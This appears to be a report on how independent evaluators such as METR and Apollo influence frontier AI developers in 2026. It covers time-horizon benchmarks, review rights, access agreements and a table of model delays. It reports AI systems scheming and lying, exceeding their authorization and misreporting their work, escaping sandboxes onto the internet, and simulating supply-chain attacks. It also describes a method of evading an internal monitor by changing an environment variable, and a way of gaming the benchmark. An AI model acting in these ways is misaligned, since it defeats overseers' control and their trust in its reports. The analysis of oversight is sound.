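The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers fairly strong rights once a review begins. They receive the risk report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise criticize both the report and the company's conduct. METR had weaker rights in May, when Anthropic could have vetoed its review.

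Anthropic also excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and says reviewers should not depend entirely on AI developers for their revenue and success. METR, which takes no fees for its evaluations, fits that description more easily than Apollo, although Apollo has other income.

The policy requires a review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and has significant redactions, or when the Trust requests one. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold. By August it had not declared that any model had, so METR's later finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold came from a voluntary review.

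Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans. They approve the report before it goes to the board. Outside reviewers receive it at about the same time as the board, so the public review will usually come after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report.

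OpenAI keeps the decision inside the company too. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that independent evaluations "supplement" the tests the company runs under the framework. Stelling and colleagues found that independent oversight was largely absent across all twelve frameworks. Seven scored zero even for involving the company's internal auditors.

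## Public research as pressure on developers

An evaluator needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model or read a confidential risk report. Once a model is public, anyone can test it and publish results that the developer can't edit. METR did its most famous work this way. Developers give METR some of the tokens for these tests for free, but METR doesn't need their approval to publish its findings.

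### How the time horizon works

METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers wanted a new measure because it was unclear what a high benchmark score meant in the real world.

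Suppose a model attempts 300 programming tasks. It completes 80 of the 100 that take a skilled programmer 12 minutes each, 50 of the 100 that take an hour each, and 20 of the 100 that take five hours each. The model's 50% time horizon is one hour, and its 80% horizon is 12 minutes. Real results are less regular. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

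A model with a one-hour horizon may take only a few minutes to finish a task. The gap between the two horizons in the example is realistic, because METR found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar when the main weakness of these models is unreliability.

In March 2025, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and estimated that the best models' horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. The table shows later progress. Its first four figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits it to The Information.

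| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

METR originally gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The higher figure probably reflects the larger set of tasks that METR adopted in January 2026.

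### The update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models' abilities. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) had just expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 took eight hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the limits of its ability. The confidence interval for the model's 12-hour time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR warned on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

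On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on much longer tasks and on more open-ended ones. Faisal reports that the horizon was still growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months. However, the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. Measuring them would be expensive, since timing three experts on each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours of skilled work.

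The models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. One task was to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models are improving, though. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a trend yet.

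OpenAI's own figures also suggest that models do less well in ordinary work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The October figures imply a 50% horizon of very roughly two hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

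One reason for the gap is that METR's original tasks were unusually tidy. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, uses METR's own published list to show that a computer could score every task, none involved working with other agents, and few punished mistakes or required careful use of limited resources. Witkin also objects that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample, and he concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will transform the economy. That conclusion is too strong, since OpenAI's agents improved substantially on real tasks over the same months. But "a work week" is still not a description of what an AI employee could do.

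### Who uses the chart

Forecasters have probably relied on the time horizon more than anyone. Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, as calling the time horizon the best benchmark available for "extrapolating to very capable AIs". Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used it to check his expectations. He had thought very fast progress might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Instead, the horizon doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 185 in 2024, which he took as a moderate acceleration without very large jumps. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), whose author now works at METR, reports the opposite mistake, with forecasts from January 2026 looking much too conservative the next month.

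Extrapolating from the chart is risky because small differences in the doubling time soon produce large differences in the forecast. A one-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches about 11 hours in two years, while one that doubles every four months reaches 64. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls the time horizon his favorite single benchmark. In spring 2026, he estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at about 40 hours, although METR's longest task was 30 hours. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) reported suggestions that the best models' horizon might be 17 weeks of work or more.

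In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared extrapolations from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, he put the time horizon on real work at nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after an adjustment. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times higher. His criticism applies more to people who extend METR's chart than to METR's measurements.

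The measure, or one very like it, has also reached governments. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes an early update to the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back. The article's evidence includes a study in which the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with 50% reliability rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025.

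*How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, reports that Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the boom is tapering off or accelerating. It adds that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart supports the global stock market. Developers' staff use it too. Witkin quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who wrote that METR's benchmark introduced many people to the idea that AI would be a big deal.

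### Attention and decisions

None of this shows that a developer changed a decision. Halden's chief executive could cite the chart in an essay calling for regulation, and its sales staff could show it to customers, without the company changing a launch date.

There are also reasons to expect the chart to have little effect on any particular release. METR often measures a model only after it is public, and it skips some models because its staff is limited. The results are also fairly predictable. Beth Barnes told The New York Times that METR hadn't expected "such a straight line", but a developer that knows the trend won't be surprised when a new model falls on it. Finally, no company is obliged to act when a model reaches a given point on the chart. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, depends on how much AI speeds up the company's progress, not on a time horizon.

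A longer horizon also raises both L, the loss from releasing a seriously flawed model, and D, the cost of delay. L rises because a more capable model could do more damage if it had a serious flaw, and D rises because customers would pay more for that model. Finding a longer horizon could therefore make Halden either more or less willing to wait, whereas evidence of a flaw would only strengthen the case for caution.

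No well-documented release delay or new safeguard resulted from a published time horizon. The best candidate for an effect on disclosure is OpenAI's research acceleration report. OpenAI sorts its agents' tasks by how long they would take a person, as METR does, and Newsroom America says OpenAI compared the results with those on METR's original tasks. That comparison depended on METR's research, but OpenAI's decision to publish its internal figures can only be said to coincide with it. OpenAI said it published them because it believes AI labs should have to track and report signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI.

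According to the same report, the time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September 2026, and OpenAI says the growth picked up after it responded to the Hugging Face attack. METR's chart had been rising for years, but OpenAI mentions the attack, which suggests that the attack is what affected its priorities.

### Scheming in public models, and tests nobody requested

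In December 2024, Apollo published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a study of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most of the models were already public. Five of the six schemed in at least one of Apollo's artificial scenarios, for example by trying to disable oversight or by lying about what they had done.

The study may have helped Apollo get access to later models. A few months after it appeared, Anthropic hired Apollo to test Claude Opus 4 for the same kind of behavior, and the results led Apollo to advise against deployment. If the study persuaded Anthropic to hire Apollo, then public research led to a private test and, through it, a disclosure. But Anthropic said more generally that it wanted to reduce the risk of blind spots, and the timing alone doesn't show that the study led to the hiring. The study explains Apollo's access to OpenAI's models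 less well, because Apollo had been testing them since GPT-4o, before the study came out.

METR's three evaluations of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, published in February, March and June 2025, had even less connection to the developers. METR didn't need their cooperation because both let anyone download their models' weights. An evaluator with the weights can run a model, train it further to look for hidden abilities, and publish whatever it finds. But it still can't learn how the developer trained the model or what the developer's own tests showed.

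Such a finding also comes too late to change the release, since a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. At most it could affect the next model. There is no public sign that DeepSeek or Qwen's developer, Alibaba, changed anything because of METR's reports. The reports' main audience may have been governments and researchers who wanted to know how capable the Chinese models were. METR has added no evaluations of this kind to its list since June 2025, although it still measures the time horizons of public models.

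### Advertising for the companies

Some people worry that a public measure of capability encourages the race it is supposed to warn about. The New York Times article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores", and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centers, hoping to keep the curve rising. If so, the chart's largest effect on developers has been to speed them up. But the article names no training run or release that a company changed for this reason, so the evidence that the chart sped developers up is no better than the evidence that it made them more careful.

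A company that wanted a higher score might also train its models in dangerous skills. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original chart had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from hacking contests, and that METR had published descriptions of many of its tasks. A developer could therefore lengthen its model's measured time horizon by training it to hack. The piece does not show that any developer did this, and METR has since added tasks, which makes this approach less effective.

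METR's staff told The New York Times that they weren't rooting for any particular outcome and wanted policymakers and the public to understand AI in time to make good decisions. Ajeya Cotra said METR chose questions for their value to the world, "and then the answers are what they are." These statements address the charge of bias better than the charge that METR's work spurs competition, because developers can still use an accurate chart as advertising.

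A better reply is that companies would compete to build such models anyway. Todd estimates that in the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew fast enough to multiply 81-fold over a year. With that much money available from customers, a high position on METR's chart is probably a minor extra incentive.

METR has also published results that reflect poorly on AI tools. In a 2025 trial, software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were actually 19% slower. METR later estimated that the tools were probably making developers about 20% faster by then. Todd cites the trial as a reason to doubt Anthropic researchers' reports that Mythos made them about four times as productive.

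## Delays and stops decided inside the companies

In 2026, frontier developers held back several models and stopped some of their training. None publicly cited an independent evaluator's finding as the reason. Usually the company's own staff or monitoring software had found the problem, and the people who knew about it worked close to someone with the authority to act. METR and Apollo may find similar problems, but they have to persuade the company from outside.

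### Who advises and who decides

Before OpenAI releases a frontier model, staff send the test results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model and can accept whatever risk remains. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, leadership may decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

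Outside evaluators are further from the decision. The advisory group may ask for an independent expert's opinion, and OpenAI arranges outside tests for some models when good tests are available. Outside input is also optional under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company meets its legal duties. In it, OpenAI credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies, so METR has a clearer influence on the rules than on any single decision made under them. A METR finding would normally reach the chief executive as part of the evidence for a recommendation, which he can reject.

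In a 2023 account of its approach to risk, OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, that had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed. A developer can evidently give an outsider a say in release decisions, though Microsoft was not neutral, since it had invested billions in OpenAI and sold its models.

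Anthropic gives its safety officer more formal power than OpenAI gives its advisory group. The Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final judgment on risk reports with the chief executive. But he is also a co-founder, with an obvious interest in the company's success. Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic let staff report suspected breaches to him anonymously, and it added more reporting channels in February 2026.

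Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to counterbalance financial interests. Anthropic designed it so that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company, and planned for them to elect a majority of the board. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trustees can't normally stop a release, but Anthropic needs their approval if it wants to justify going ahead with a high-risk model on the grounds that its rivals pose similar risks. There is no public sign that the Trust has ever refused approval.

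### What the companies held back in 2026

The table lists delays and stops that became public, with the triggers that the companies or the press reported.

| When (2026) | What the company delayed or stopped | Reported trigger | Outside finding on a related problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release | The company's judgment that the model was too dangerous for the public | None reported |
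| July | OpenAI pulled back an unreleased model from internal use | Incidents during internal use | None reported |
| July | OpenAI paused research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack |
| August 7 | OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Internal tests of hacking ability | None reported |
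| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and its largest run for longer | The attack and the Astra tests | METR and Redwood published on the attack after the pause |
| August | Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | Models reached live outside systems during tests | None reported |
| By mid-September | Meta delayed a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | None reported |
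| September | OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days | An agent got past network controls during training | None reported |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar fault in GPT-6 Astra |
| October to November | Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Work on security and alignment | METR was measuring acceleration inside Anthropic |
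| By November | Anthropic kept some newer models from general release | Its misuse filters needed improvement | None reported |

Incidents account wholly or partly for five of the eleven entries. No company said that a government had ordered it to stop. The entries overlap because the Hugging Face attack contributed to two of OpenAI's pauses.

Meta gave the least information. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had cited the Muse delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down. Outsiders can't tell from that whether Meta's staff or an outside tester found a fault, or whether the model wasn't ready.

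### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of an internal test stopping a release, because OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and gave specific reasons for holding it back. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In tests, it sometimes continued a project without asking permission and didn't always tell the user accurately what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the public doesn't know which ones.

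OpenAI had made GPT-6.1 Astra less likely to give up on difficult tasks. That persistence is valuable in a product meant to work alone for long periods, but it can also lead an agent to exceed the limits of its task. By holding the model back, OpenAI gave up a commercial improvement, at least for a while. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time, which sounds more like a delay than a cancellation.

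A finding by the UK's AI Security Institute may have contributed to the decision. The institute had tested the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found the model more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks compromise software that other people depend on. The Next Web put the rate at 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. Jain also gave GPT-6.1's tendency to exceed its authorization as one of the reasons for shelving it.

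The institute's results became public on the day the Wall Street Journal reported the shelving, but OpenAI had probably seen them earlier, and they could have made the company stricter about the next model. But Jain's published remarks don't mention the results, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra itself in early September. OpenAI also had more reassuring evidence of its own about GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious misalignment warnings for the model as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

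These two results are compatible, because a model can behave better in routine coding and worse when it has an opportunity to attack. OpenAI released the model that worried a government tester and held back the one that did badly on the company's own tests. That difference is suggestive, but one pair of models is too few to establish a pattern, and the released product had filters that the institute's test left out.

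Evaluators could also have helped to stop GPT-6.1 without testing it. OpenAI had already adopted tests for covert behavior from its work with Apollo. If either of the two evaluations came from that work, Apollo supplied part of the evidence against the release, even though the press would be correct to call the trigger an internal test.

OpenAI's newer training rules may also reflect outside influence that isn't visible. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines, published on September 29, that call for developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set thresholds for blocking further work. Apollo had been reporting such recognition in OpenAI's models for a year. The coverage doesn't identify the source of OpenAI's idea, so the rule can't be attributed to Apollo's reports, though it coincided with them.

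### Restricting models that can hack

In April, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for the public. Instead of delaying it outright, the company limited access to vetted users through a program called Glasswing. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorized group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

METR had tested a snapshot's ability to do AI research in March. That test is unlikely to explain the restriction, because the model's most worrying skill was hacking. OpenAI and Google have also limited access to their most capable hacking tools, and Futurum Group concluded that the three companies made these decisions independently of one another.

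Restricting access usually sets a developer back less than waiting, for the same reason that a filter set Halden back less than a delay. The developer can still work with selected customers and learn from how they use the model. Amodei nevertheless wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June. In his November essay, he claimed more broadly that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

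On August 7, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls, after preliminary tests suggested that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking under OpenAI's own framework. The 2025 version of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches that level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the stricter controls still applied to paused Astra work on August 18.

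OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt in which some Astra training and evaluation already met the new requirements, but a significant number of other jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. It later required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use the model.

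The framework, written in advance, prompted OpenAI's staff to act before the model had harmed anyone. If METR's original proposal helped produce such rules at OpenAI, it contributed indirectly to the limits on Astra. But OpenAI worked out many of the details of its response under pressure. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was still rewriting it as its models approached or reached that level.

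### Stopping a run within minutes

Outside evaluators cannot switch off a training run, as some employees can. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased research model after several incidents. In one, the model had instructions to keep its benchmark results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. A test timed for the model's public release would have come too late.

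After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave staff a standing instruction to stop suspicious activity. If its monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

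On September 20, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. If this was one of the most serious alerts, staff took far longer than the August instructions allowed. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

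OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of receiving an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It is built into the systems that run the models, so research teams don't each need their own off switch. Someone still has to give the order, and the delay in September seems to have come between the alert and the stop.

Insiders can also miss problems they have the authority to fix. Before July, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on internal coding agents and large training runs, which staff considered the riskiest. It didn't cover every training run or test in which a model used tools, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. An outsider might have exposed the gap by asking which runs nobody monitored, though METR or any other outsider might not have thought to ask.

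### Warnings that lost

OpenAI's own testers have also failed to slow a launch. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had compressed its safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but that the company was rethinking its approach. METR's report on GPT-4o came out months after the release, too late to help employees who wanted more time.

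OpenAI announced the board's Safety and Security Committee in the same month as the launch (OpenAI, 2025), so the committee was not a response to the newspaper's account. OpenAI made a bigger change in April 2025, when it revised its framework to rely more on automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases. The advisory group can ask for slower, deeper testing when it needs more evidence. Automated tests make it easier to finish on time, but they don't give a worried tester the right to postpone a launch. Also in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting days for evaluations that had previously taken months.

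On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company wrote a week later that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and this was the only warning OpenAI had, because it had no specific test for flattery. It released the update on the basis of the test and trial results, and later called that decision a mistake.

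OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Users had complained publicly within days, which led OpenAI to act when the testers' private complaints had not. In Halden's terms, the testers had raised OpenAI's estimate of p, the chance of a serious flaw, by too little to change its decision. Once the update was public, OpenAI no longer had to estimate that chance, and its reputation suffered more each day the update remained in use.

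OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a score. Seventeen months later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved and described its work, which is consistent with that promise. But this time Jain could also point to two evaluations on which the model had done worse, so it remains unclear whether a tester's unease alone would now be enough to block a launch.

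### What insiders know and what they stand to lose

Employees often learn of a fault while it is still easy to fix. They can examine training data, compare model snapshots and repeat a test as often as they need. An outside evaluator with ten days of API access could not have discovered that a dataset was missing from Claude Opus 4's training.

Employees of an AI developer depend on it for their jobs, and many own shares in it. Suppose a researcher owns $5 million in shares. A delay that lowered the share price by 2% would cost the researcher $100,000 on paper, while a METR evaluator who recommended the same delay would lose nothing directly. Many employees would still give honest advice. The incentive is probably most dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous, because a researcher can then choose the convenient interpretation without feeling dishonest.

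A company can also reorganize the people who give the warnings. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July, the month of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. Either way, nobody outside OpenAI had a say in what happened to the team, whereas OpenAI could not have restructured an independent evaluator such as METR.

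Competition affects both the staff and the written rules. OpenAI's rules let it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI's own leadership would decide whether it had met them. InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that, after its autumn pause, OpenAI complained that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other labs applied similar standards. Independent evaluators who worked at several companies might be able to reassure a cautious developer about other labs' standards, which its own staff can't do.

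Outside testing doesn't automatically provide the independence that insiders lack. Mowshowitz writes that the major labs already use third-party testing, but that this doesn't mean the tests constrain them. An outside evaluator may be more willing than an employee to recommend a delay, but either recommendation would go to the same chief executive.

### Stops the public never hears about

Companies choose which of their internal stops to disclose, so the table is a biased sample. OpenAI had little choice but to disclose the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had already announced it. Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay in a prospectus, where omitting a significant risk could have had legal consequences. With the Mythos restriction and GPT-6.1 Astra, disclosure also let the companies present themselves as careful.

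A delay with none of these features may never become public. If Halden's staff find a flaw in March and move an unannounced launch from April to May, outsiders will see only a launch in May. Evaluators might have prompted some of these hidden delays. Ordinary engineering problems might have prompted others, even if the company later describes them as caution.

Tech Trenches makes a related complaint that Anthropic kept releasing products and delayed only a training run that outsiders could not see. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the company had intended to put that model into ChatGPT and Codex.

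Warnings that a company overrules become public in a different way. The public learned of the rushed testing of GPT-4o because employees talked to a newspaper, and OpenAI explained the testers' doubts about the 2025 update only after the update had failed in public. If a company ignores a warning and nothing visibly goes wrong, the company has no reason to mention the warning, and employees have less reason to risk their jobs by disclosing it. Comparing the eleven entries in the table with the two GPT-4o cases therefore can't show how often internal warnings succeed.

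## What access agreements let evaluators see and say

An outside evaluator can examine only what the developer has agreed to show it, whereas an employee can usually open the logs or ask a colleague. The access agreement often also determines what the evaluator may publish. Developers either opt in to an outside evaluation or commission and pay for one. As Kalkar and colleagues point out, the developer controls the terms in both cases.

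### What outsiders miss

Kalkar and colleagues cite two papers on how those terms have worked. Charnock and others reported that developers limit what evaluators can learn about a model, and Stosz and others reported that developers demand results on extremely short deadlines. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for one company, including METR, Apollo and the US and UK government institutes, none of which had more than three weeks of continuous access before release.

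*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and seven co-authors, compares past AI evaluations with onsite inspections in industries such as banking and nuclear power. It found that most outside tests relied on API access, which reveals very little about how the company supervises the model.

In March 2026, METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found a flaw that API access to Claude would not have revealed. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's own agents. Changing a single environment variable, a setting stored outside a program's code, made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so it was much less likely to monitor that agent. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

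Even with on-site access, evaluators can be unable to check everything relevant. METR and Redwood Research had two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack and later returned for four more, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could question staff about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and they asked for a fuller set of transcripts. But they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt described the agents' output as often wrong or overconfident.

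### The September promises and the first paid evaluator

On September 12, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Neither promise settled who the evaluators would be, who would pay them or what they could publish.

Ten days later, OpenAI named four areas it wanted safety assessors to examine and seven principles it wanted them to follow, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the findings are published.

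Delaying publication until the developer can respond makes more sense for some findings than for others. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats security vulnerabilities separately from flaws in a model's behavior, and gives developers advance notice of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit and engineers could specifically fix. An evaluator who discovers a prompt that defeats every filter should probably keep it private until the developer has blocked it. But if a model often lies to its users, the developer might need months to train the behavior away, and users who knew about it could check the model's work in the meantime.

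Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work, which is led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic wrote on its blog that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources (CNBC, 2026).

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the evaluation fee. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies had been running a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet. If Accenture published a damaging report, it could lose the evaluation contract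 and some of the goodwill its other business with Anthropic depends on.

A practical argument for hiring a firm like Accenture anyway is that the nonprofits are tiny. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, although it has raised much more recently. If every frontier developer wanted a permanent team of outside evaluators, METR and Apollo could not supply them all. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model, and that an auditor has to be able to publish an unfavorable report without losing its business.

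### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In the second week of October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because the companies feared that trade secrets would leak. On October 14, METR published proposed terms that called for private interviews with staff, timely publication of its assessments, and openness about any redactions and limits on its access.

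Anthropic announced an agreement with METR the day after METR's proposal. That is too soon for the proposal to have produced the deal, but METR had presumably been asking for similar things in private. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The press coverage may have helped, or the two sides may already have been close to agreement.

The agreement gives six METR employees Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

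Excluding customer conversations is easy to defend, since Anthropic's customers never agreed to let METR read them. Excluding legally privileged material could matter more, because a company that asks its lawyers to investigate an incident might prevent METR from seeing part of the investigation. The model's architecture is an obvious trade secret, but METR would want to know how it affects the amount of reasoning that appears in the text monitors read, if it does.

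Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, as it could in May. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR had obtained something close to these publication terms once before. In the posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, it explained that the four participating companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR also said in the report that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell a trivial redaction from a crucial one. METR needed to make one again within three weeks of the new agreement, when it published its heavily redacted report on acceleration.

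Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which the table summarizes from Reuters' account.

| Tier | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined question | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Anything, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge | None yet |
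| Third | Nearly what an employee can | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

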